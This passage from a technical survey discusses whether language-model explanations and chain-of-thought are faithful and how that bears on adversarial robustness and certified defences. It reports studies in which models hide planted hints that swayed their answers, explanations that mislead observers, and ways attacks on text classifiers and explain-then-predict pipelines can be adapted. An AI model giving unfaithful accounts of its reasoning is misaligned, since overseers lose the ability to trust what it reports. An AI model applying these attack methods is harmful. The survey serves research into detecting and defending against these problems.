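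*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) adapted two of these tests and found that corrupting the reasoning changed the answer much more often when the model had split the problem into subquestions.

Newer work also looks inside the network. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) corrupts one reasoning step at a time and tracks the model's internal states on logic, arithmetic and bracket-matching tasks. It aims to find where in the reasoning a step most influences the answer, and to distinguish a real breakdown in the reasoning from a superficial change in the output. It uses only examples that the model answered correctly before any step was corrupted, so its results do not cover reasoning that leads to mistakes.

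### Planted hints

A planted hint is a cue that points to an answer without being a reason for it. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025), Chua and Evans began the prompt with easy questions that had a black square beside each correct answer. They then asked a harder question with the square beside an option that might be wrong. If the model switched to the marked option, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the square as a hint.

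Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the models not trained to reason at length, mentioned it in 3% of cases. The reasoning models mentioned it more often (17% for Qwen, 25% for DeepSeek and 35% for Gemini), but still usually left it out. A white square gave similar results, so the models were probably not just recognising a published test.

This kind of experiment tests both robustness and faithfulness. The square is a spurious cue, so a robust model's answer should not change when it is added. If the answer does change, a faithful explanation should mention the square. Researchers can measure faithfulness this way only on questions where the answer changed, so the percentage of hints mentioned can be misleading by itself. Suppose one model follows the hint on 40 of 100 questions and mentions it on 20 of those, while another follows it on 4 and mentions it on 1. The first model has the higher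 percentage, 50% against 25%, but the hint changed 20 of its answers without being mentioned, compared with only 3 of the other model's.

As models learn to ignore such hints, fewer cases remain in which to measure faithfulness. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) call this the "vanishing signal problem" in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They quote Anthropic's statement, in its documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, that the company had no viable dedicated test of whether reasoning is faithful.

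One way to keep a strong signal is to put the hint into the reasoning itself. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserts a passage telling the model to leave out an obvious answer, such as Einstein. Some passages give a mild reason, for example that pseudo-scientific groups have co-opted Einstein's name, and others declare a hatred of humans. The insertions affected the answers, but the accounts that the models gave afterwards were unfaithful because they did not disclose this. The experiment therefore separates the effect of reasoning on the output from the faithfulness of the later account.

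### Predicting what the model will do next

Mayne and colleagues used a test that does not depend on tricking the model. They reason that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict how the model will behave on similar inputs. For example, a model judges whether a patient has heart disease and explains its answer. An observer, which is another language model, then predicts the answer for a patient who differs in one or two features such as age, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation brings:

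(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the explanation raises the observer's accuracy from 70% to 79%, the score is 9/30, or 30%.

The researchers tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of questions from seven datasets. The pairs came from real records in health, business and similar areas, and from moral dilemmas about self-driving cars. Five observer models made the predictions. Every tested model's explanations helped them, with scores from 11.0% to 36.5%. In absolute terms, the observers' accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points.

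In about 6% to 15% of cases, the explanation was so misleading that all five observers made the wrong prediction after reading it. For instance, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car run over four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it would not actively intervene when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. The average score on these moral dilemmas was 6.0%, compared with 42.8% on a diabetes dataset.

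An explanation can help an observer predict a model's answers without describing how the model reached them, as Hase and colleagues' results with LAS had already suggested. Mayne and colleagues therefore replaced each explanation with one that a model from another family had written for the same answer. The score fell in all five families, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 points. For GPT-5 models, it fell from 35.9% to 31.7%. The consistent drop is evidence that a model's own explanations contain some information about it that other models' explanations lack. But most of the benefit comes from information that another capable model could supply, such as which symptoms usually point to heart disease.

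The test also does not establish that the explanation influenced the answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the model explained before or after answering, and both kinds of explanation count equally in the score. The test is better suited to showing whether users can rely on an explanation than whether an explain-then-predict model uses it.

### Where the tests disagree

Tests of faithfulness often disagree, even on the same models. Across Siegel and colleagues' experiments, the original insertion test explained only 6% of the variation in an established correlation-based score, whereas their own phi-CCT explained 92%. Ambsdorf (2022), in *Benchmarking Faithfulness*, proposed three measures for models that answer questions about images. One compares the parts of the input that matter for the answer with those that matter for the explanation, and the other two test whether those parts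 are sufficient and necessary. The three measures did not always correlate.

Faithfulness also depends on the type of explanation. In *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) had models explain a label in ways that the models themselves could check. The models edited a text so that the label would change, listed the words without which no label would be possible, or blacked out those words. The researchers then gave the altered text to the same model in a new conversation. When classifying film reviews, Llama 2 was most faithful when it edited the text, Mistral when it listed words, and Falcon 40B when it blacked them out. The pattern was different for other tasks, and Madsen and colleagues concluded that users should not trust such explanations in general.

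The clearest disagreement is about model size.

| Study | What counts as faithful | Effect of size |
|---|---|---|
| Lanham and colleagues | The answer changes when the reasoning changes | Larger models less faithful on most tasks |
| Siegel and colleagues | Explanations mention the words that change the label | Larger models more faithful |
| Mayne and colleagues | Explanations help an observer predict the model | Improves with size for Qwen 3, no clear trend for commercial models |

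These results can all be true. A larger model can often answer a science question without writing out any steps, so cutting or corrupting the steps doesn't change its answer. The same model may be better at identifying the words that matter to its decision. Its explanation would then describe the decision more accurately but influence it less. This is a problem for an explain-then-predict model, because an explanation can make the label more robust only if the label depends on it.

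## Whether robustness can be guaranteed, and whether faithfulness is needed for it

After-attack accuracy only covers the altered inputs that an attack program tried. A guarantee would have to cover every input that an attacker could produce under agreed rules. Koulakos and colleagues wrote that "guaranteeing robustness" requires no evaluation of explanation quality or faithfulness. Yet in their limitations section, they call faithfulness the most prominent open problem and key to better robustness. Whether these statements conflict depends on what a guarantee requires.

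### The condition for a guarantee

Let *S*(*x*) be the set of permitted variants of an input *x*, such as every sentence that an attacker can make by replacing at most *R* words with synonyms from a fixed table. A two-stage pipeline with explainer *E* and predictor *C* has a stable label at *x* if

*C*(*E*(*x′*)) = *C*(*E*(*x*)) for every *x′* in *S*(*x*)

*SAFER* (2020), a paper on provable defences for text classifiers, applies the same condition to any classifier and also requires the label to be correct.

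A pipeline meets the condition if its explainer writes the same explanation for every variant, or if it writes different explanations that all lead the predictor to the same label. For example, "A pair is a couple" and "If they are walking hand in hand, they are walking together" both support entailment. A stable explanation is therefore sufficient but not necessary for a stable label.

The condition concerns only which outputs go with which inputs, not whether an explanation is true or gives the explainer's actual reasons. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022), a review of the field's mathematical definitions, also treats an explanation's robustness and faithfulness as separate properties. It defines robustness as how little the explanation changes when the input changes slightly.

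### How often the label changes

Suppose someone alters an input at random in a permitted way. Let *A* be the event that the explanation changes and *B* the event that the label changes. For any model,

P(*B*) = P(*A*) · P(*B* | *A*) + P(not *A*) · P(*B* | not *A*)

In a two-stage pipeline, an unchanged explanation means an unchanged label, which makes the last term zero:

P(label changes) = P(explanation changes) × P(label changes, given that the explanation changes)

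Suppose that 300 of 1,000 altered inputs lead to a new explanation, and that 120 of those 300 explanations lead to a new label. The chance of a changed label is then 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. Developers could halve this chance by teaching the explainer more synonyms, so that only 150 explanations change, or by training the predictor on more varied wording, so that only 60 of the 300 new explanations lead to a new label.

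A single model that predicts from both the input and its explanation keeps the extra term. If its label changed in 5% of the 700 cases where the explanation stayed the same, those 35 changes would raise the total from 12% to 15.5%.

Evidence suggests that the quality of the explanation also matters for language models that reason before answering. *Brittlebench* (2026) found that changes to these models' prompts lowered the quality of their reasoning, and that better reasoning was associated with correct answers. It concludes that reasoning reduces the effect of a prompt change mainly when the change has not damaged the reasoning itself. *Bounds of Chain-of-Thought Robustness* (2025) found that answers fluctuated more as the disturbance to the input grew, with a correlation of 0.619. The fluctuation levelled off for large disturbances, which the paper attributes to a ceiling in its measure.

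A low average chance of change is still far from a guarantee, because an attacker can try many variants. If each attempt had an independent 12% chance of changing the label, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds would be

1 − 0.88²⁰ ≈ 0.92

Even if each attempt had only a 1% chance of changing the label, the chance that at least one of 20 independent attempts would change it is about 18%. Real attempts are not independent, and attack programs try the most promising words first. A guarantee requires that no permitted variant of the input changes the label.

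### Faithful but fragile, unfaithful but robust

A pipeline can produce a faithful explanation and still predict the wrong label. Under a TextFooler attack, one explainer wrote "An old fella is not a man." Nobody has tested whether this sentence reflects the explainer's internal computation, but if the explainer did treat "fella" and "man" as different, the explanation accurately describes the mistake that produced the wrong label.

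For the opposite case, imagine a pipeline whose explainer writes a sensible sentence about each pair, but whose predictor always answers "neutral". The sentences are unfaithful because they have no influence on the label, yet no change to the input can alter the label. This useless model would label about a third of the SNLI test pairs correctly, both before and after any attack. In seven of the eight attack settings used by Koulakos and colleagues, that is higher than the after-attack accuracy of all four of their pipelines. After-attack accuracy therefore means little without the accuracy before the attack. *SAFER* requires the label to be correct, which excludes the pairs this model gets wrong, but it would still count the remaining third as robust.

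Label-first models, which predict before writing an explanation, are a more useful example. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) distinguishes faithfulness in the usual sense, which it calls "explanatory", from causal faithfulness, which also requires the prediction to depend on the written explanation. Label-first models cannot be causally faithful, yet training on explanations made some of them more robust to unfamiliar data.

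Neither kind of faithfulness is therefore necessary or sufficient for a stable label. However, the written explanation can protect the label only if the label causally depends on it. A two-stage pipeline has this dependence by design, but the same dependence gives an attacker a way to change the label through the explanation.

### Do robustness and faithfulness go together in practice?

Robustness and faithfulness can be logically separate and still tend to occur together. If robust models usually had faithful explanations, a test of one property would provide some evidence about the other. Two studies have examined this for explanations computed after the model has chosen its label, which score how much each part of the input mattered. The models in these studies don't explain before predicting, so the results apply only indirectly to explain-then-predict models.

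#### Robustness training on text classifiers

Li, He and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification with Robustness Improvement*, trained BERT on six collections of reviews with a method called REGEX. One part of the method makes the classifier more robust by finding the small shift in the word vectors that most changes the output, then training the classifier to change less. It also penalises large changes in the error from small changes in the input. The other part hides the words with the lowest importance scores and trains the network's attention to follow those scores.

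The researchers measured faithfulness by sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Sufficiency is how well the classifier keeps its prediction when it receives only the highest-scoring words, and comprehensiveness is how far its confidence falls when those words are removed. On film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, with words scored by DeepLift, REGEX raised sufficiency from 0.42 to 0.71 and comprehensiveness from 0.25 to 0.52.

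The robustness training seemed to contribute more to faithfulness than the attention training did. The two DeepLift scores were 0.42 and 0.17 without robustness training, and 0.64 and 0.44 without attention training. However, removing only one of the two robustness techniques lowered sufficiency further than removing both, to 0.31 or 0.32. The researchers suggest that the techniques interact or that the results vary by chance. Either way, faithfulness did not rise steadily with the amount of robustness training.

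Some of the improvement may be unrelated to faithfulness. The paper also reports scores for randomly chosen words, which should explain nothing. The table shows the results for reviews of musical instruments, first for ordinary training and then for REGEX.

| How the program picked the words | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| DeepLift | 0.21 → 0.82 | 0.29 → 0.56 |
| Integrated gradients (another scoring method) | 0.17 → 0.58 | 0.29 → 0.19 |
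| At random | 0.16 → 0.52 | 0.26 → 0.16 |

Random words became almost as sufficient as the words that integrated gradients picked, probably because the REGEX classifier keeps its prediction when most of a review is missing, whichever words remain. If so, sufficiency partly measures the classifier's robustness to missing text, and a link between robustness and this kind of faithfulness would follow almost automatically. But DeepLift's lead over random words grew from 0.05 to 0.30, so better explanations probably account for some of the gain.

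Li and colleagues ran one attack, on 400 film reviews, which expanded or shortened contractions and swapped names. It succeeded against 3.23% of the reviews that the REGEX classifier had labelled correctly, compared with 11.71% for the ordinary classifier. The REGEX classifier was 3 points less accurate than the ordinary classifier before the attack and 5.2 points more accurate after it. Training for robustness mostly coincided with higher faithfulness scores in this study, but the study did not test whether making explanations more faithful makes labels more robust.

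#### Explanation-guided training on images

Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, found no such dependable link in image models. They placed small pictures of clothing on photographs and trained networks to name the clothing. They also added a spurious cue, either a coloured square in the corner, a particular kind of background or a tint over the whole image. In the strongest version, the cue matched the label 95% of the time. They then tested the networks on images where the cue was random.

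They compared several ways of using an outline of the clothing during training. Removing the background and training on the clothing alone helped most, raising accuracy on the random-cue images by up to 4.8 points on average. Methods that pushed the explanation towards the clothing made explanations look better, with up to 14 points more of the importance score falling on the clothing, but raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points on average.

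The researchers measured faithfulness by damaging the parts of the image that an explanation ranked as important and checking whether the output changed accordingly. In the setting with the strongest background cue, training on the clothing alone made a standard network, ResNet18, more accurate and more reliant on the clothing, but its faithfulness scores fell for all six explanation methods. In contrast, a network that relied on the coloured square was fragile, but its explanations could be highly faithful because they pointed to the square, the source of that fragility.

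These training methods improved faithfulness more often in a second network, a vision transformer, though no method was consistently best. Dembinsky and colleagues chose each method's settings by its accuracy on the same random-cue images used to report its results, which probably makes the accuracy gains look somewhat larger than they are. Their main finding, that models selected for robustness were not reliably more faithful, does not depend on the size of those gains.

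Both studies measure faithfulness by damaging the input, and robustness training changes how a model responds to damaged input. A change in the faithfulness score may therefore reflect the model's altered response to damage as well as the accuracy of the explanation.

### Why surviving an attack is not a guarantee

An attack can fail because no permitted variant changes the label, or because the attack program did not find one that does. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) showed that the second case can be common. Attack programs with access to a network often follow its gradients, which indicate which changes to the input would most increase the network's error. Some defences make these gradients useless without removing the inputs that fool the network. The paper examined nine defences accepted at a leading conference and circumvented seven with attacks adapted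 to each defence.

The same thing can happen with text classifiers, even when the attacker uses only confidence scores. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, demonstrated this by changing nothing except how confident a classifier appears. A classifier gives each label *c* a raw score *l*, and computes its confidence in that label as

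exp(*l*_c / *T*) / Σ exp(*l*_i / *T*)

where the sum runs over all labels and the temperature *T* is normally 1. The label with the highest raw score wins at any temperature, so changing *T* never changes a prediction.

Suppose there are two labels and the right one leads by 4, which gives a confidence of 98.2%. If deleting a word reduces the lead to 3, the confidence falls to 95.3%, and the attack program can use that drop to rank the word's importance. At a temperature of 0.1, the leads become 40 and 30. Both confidences are then so close to 100% that a computer may round them to the same number, which would leave the program unable to rank the words.

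Raina and colleagues applied this change to a classifier of film reviews. Its accuracy under TextFooler appeared to rise from 17.82% to 54.35%, although it still made the same prediction for every text. They then adapted the attack by rescaling the classifier's scores to a sensible range, searching for altered texts with the rescaled version, and submitting those texts to the original. Accuracy fell back to 17.82%.

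Some published training methods had accidentally created the same illusion. One appeared to have 56.54% accuracy under TextFooler, but had only 18.36% under the adapted attack. The check can also confirm real improvements. Training with a very high temperature raised accuracy from 18.79% to 26.83%, measured after rescaling.

#### Adapting an attack to a pipeline

A two-stage pipeline can hide information from an attack program in a similar way, because explainers like those of Koulakos and colleagues write only the most probable next word. Suppose an explainer gives "is" a probability of 0.90 and "cannot" 0.05 as the next word, and these change to 0.55 and 0.40 after the attacker replaces one word of the input. The explainer still writes "is", so the program would rank the replaced word as unimportant, although one more replacement might be enough to change the explanation.

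Rescaling the predictor's confidence would not help, because identical explanations give identical scores at any temperature. An adapted attack would have to use the explainer's probabilities. It could rank each input word by how much replacing it lowers the probability of the original explanation, and so detect progress before the explanation's text changes. Koulakos and colleagues do not report such an attack, so it is unknown how much of their pipelines' advantage comes from the attack's search failing.

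Hiding the explainer's probabilities would not be a reliable defence either. *RL-ATTACK* compares its method with attacks that receive only the predicted label, and one of these reduced the accuracy of an ordinary BERT classifier on SNLI to 1.30%. That attack needed 1,000 queries, compared with 13 for *RL-ATTACK*. It also changed 15.9% of the words, so some of its successes may involve changes in meaning.

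### Certified defences

A certified defence proves that no permitted variant can change the label of a given input. With a small enough set, testing every variant is already a proof. Suppose each of the eight words in a hypothesis has five synonyms, and an attacker may replace at most two words. The number of versions, including the original, is

1 + 8 × 5 + 28 × 25 = 741

because there are 28 ways to choose two words out of eight. A developer could run a pipeline on all 741 and count the labels, without reading a single explanation. If the attacker may replace all eight words, the number rises to 6⁸, or about 1.7 million. For a premise of 18 words it is about 100 trillion, and testing every version is no longer practical.

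*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019) was an early attempt to prove robustness without such a search. One method first finds, for each word, the range of values that the vectors of its permitted synonyms cover. It then computes, layer by layer, lower and upper bounds on each number in the network. If the lower bound on the right label's score is above the upper bound on every other label's score, no combination of synonyms can change the prediction. The bounds tend to widen with each layer, so a proof can fail even when no combination would change the prediction.

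Other work measures how large a change a model can withstand. *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2022) defines a robustness radius, the number of words an attacker can replace with permitted candidates without changing the label. *Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation* (2020) proves for some texts and networks that replacing any single word with any other, even an ungrammatical one, leaves the label unchanged.

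Such a strong guarantee is not always desirable, because some replacements change the correct label, such as replacing "kid" with "girl" in a hypothesis. A certificate that includes such a replacement would prove that the model keeps a label that has become wrong.

#### Voting over random versions

Randomised smoothing is a method of certification that does not need to examine the network's layers. The system makes many copies of the input, replaces words in each copy with random synonyms, and outputs the label that the model gives most often. An attacker who changes a word changes only some of the random copies. If the change can affect at most a share *d* of the copies, the winning label loses at most *d* of the votes and any rival gains at most *d*. The winner is therefore safe whenever

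(winner's share) − (runner-up's share) > 2*d*

With shares of 0.85 and 0.10, the difference is 0.75, so the label is certified if *d* is 0.3 (2*d* = 0.6) but not if *d* is 0.4 (2*d* = 0.8). In practice, the system estimates the shares from a sample, so the certificate holds only with high probability. *Text-CRS* (2023) offers a general framework for certifying text models against synonym replacement and other attacks.

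A developer could apply smoothing to a whole pipeline, since it requires only labels. This would be slow because the explainer would have to write an explanation for each of perhaps a thousand copies of the input. The quality of the explanations would matter only through its effect on the votes, and their faithfulness would not be part of the calculation.

Smoothing would also weaken the main attraction of a pipeline, which is that the user receives the text that determined the label. If, say, 850 of 1,000 explanations led to the winning label, any single explanation shown to the user would have contributed only one vote. The label would be provably robust, but the user would no longer receive an explanation that is faithful by construction.

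#### Certifying the explainer

Keeping a single explanation would require a proof about the explainer. For an explainer that always writes the most probable next word, the proof could proceed one word at a time.

1. Compute bounds on the score of every possible first word, over all permitted variants of the input.
2. Check that the lowest possible score of the word originally written is above the highest possible score of every other word. If so, the explainer writes the same first word for every variant.
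3. Treat that word as fixed, and repeat the check for the next word until the explanation ends.

If every check succeeds, the explanation is the same for all variants and the predictor needs no separate certificate. But each check involves tens of thousands of possible words, and a ten-word explanation needs at least ten checks, so certifying the explanation is much harder than certifying a classifier with three labels. When a check fails, the developer has to find every sentence the explainer might write from that point and test whether the predictor gives them all the same label.

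A developer who proves that a selecting model's explainer always keeps the same positions would still need a certificate for the predictor on the selected text, because an attacker may have replaced a word at one of those positions. Added distracting text is easier to handle. If the explainer provably drops any added sentence and the predictor ignores the position of the remaining text, the added text cannot affect the label.

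A crude method can also guarantee robustness for any pipeline. Before the explainer receives the text, a program could replace every word with one representative from a fixed group of synonyms, so that "fella", "guy" and "man" all become "man". If each word belongs to one group and the attacker can replace words only within groups, the explainer receives the same text for every permitted variant. The label then cannot change, however poor or unfaithful the explanations are. But the model can no longer use any distinction within a group. If "walks" and "strolls" share a group, it cannot tell that strolling is a slower way of walking.

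This construction supports the claim by Koulakos and colleagues, taken literally, because it guarantees stable labels without evaluating any explanation. Their own pipelines had no such guarantee, and most attacks on them succeeded.

### Why faithfulness may still be worth checking

A certificate covers only the changes it was proved for. For example, a proof about synonym substitutions does not cover distracting sentences, or a new dataset in which a spurious cue no longer appears with its usual label. To judge how a model will handle untested changes, a developer needs some idea of how the model produces its labels.

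Suppose two models have the same robustness certificate for synonyms and the same accuracy on every available test, but one compares the premise with the hypothesis, while the other answers "contradiction" whenever the hypothesis contains "nobody". From a faithful explanation of the second model's answer, the developer would learn that it relies on "nobody" and know what to test next. If the explanation were unfaithful and talked about a violinist, the developer would not learn of the weakness from it and might test sentences about musicians.

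Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) make a general version of this argument in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*. They point out that two models can behave identically on a benchmark even though one reasons soundly and the other relies on a brittle shortcut. Explanations could reveal the difference, but only if researchers can test them in ways that could prove them wrong, reproduce them on other data and use them to predict new behaviour.

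The paper's main example is a translation system that has to choose a grammatical gender for "the doctor" in Spanish. Suppose that every doctor in the training data is male and every man is a doctor. A part of the network that activates for doctors then looks the same as one that activates for men. Only sentences that separate the two, such as one about a female doctor, can show which description is right. The paper argues that an explanation that remains valid across such changes should also be faithful.

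That argument is about the robustness of explanations, not labels. It also has a gap, because a model could give the same false reason under every variation, which would make its explanation stable but unfaithful. The paper is a position paper and does not test the claim experimentally. By its own assessment, none of four common families of explanation methods meets all three of its standards.

The paper gives another reason to want faithful explanations. It cites Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), who found that inference models trained on data with cues in the hypothesis do not necessarily rely on those cues when they also receive the premise. Finding a cue in the training data therefore does not show that a model uses it. Without a faithful explanation, a developer would have to test each suspected cue separately.

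The best evidence that explanations can help with untested inputs comes from Mayne and colleagues, who found that language models' explanations helped observers predict the models' answers to similar questions. The result also held when observers read the model's reasoning instead of the explanation written for users. However, Mayne and colleagues did not test whether explanations help predict how a model responds to an attack.

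The explanations also misled observers more often about the features most relevant to the task, which are the ones a developer most needs to understand. When models predicted people's incomes, an explanation was about 1.4 times as likely to mislead all five observers if education had changed, and about 1.25 times as likely if occupation had changed. Changes in sex, race or age made no difference.

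Tests of faithfulness are themselves uncertain because, as Sun notes, every available test is a proxy and the conclusions can vary between tasks and models. A developer can avoid relying on those tests by treating an explanation as a suggestion for the next experiment. If a model's explanation for a label cites the word "nobody", the developer can write pairs that contain "nobody" and whose correct label is entailment, then count how many the model gets wrong.
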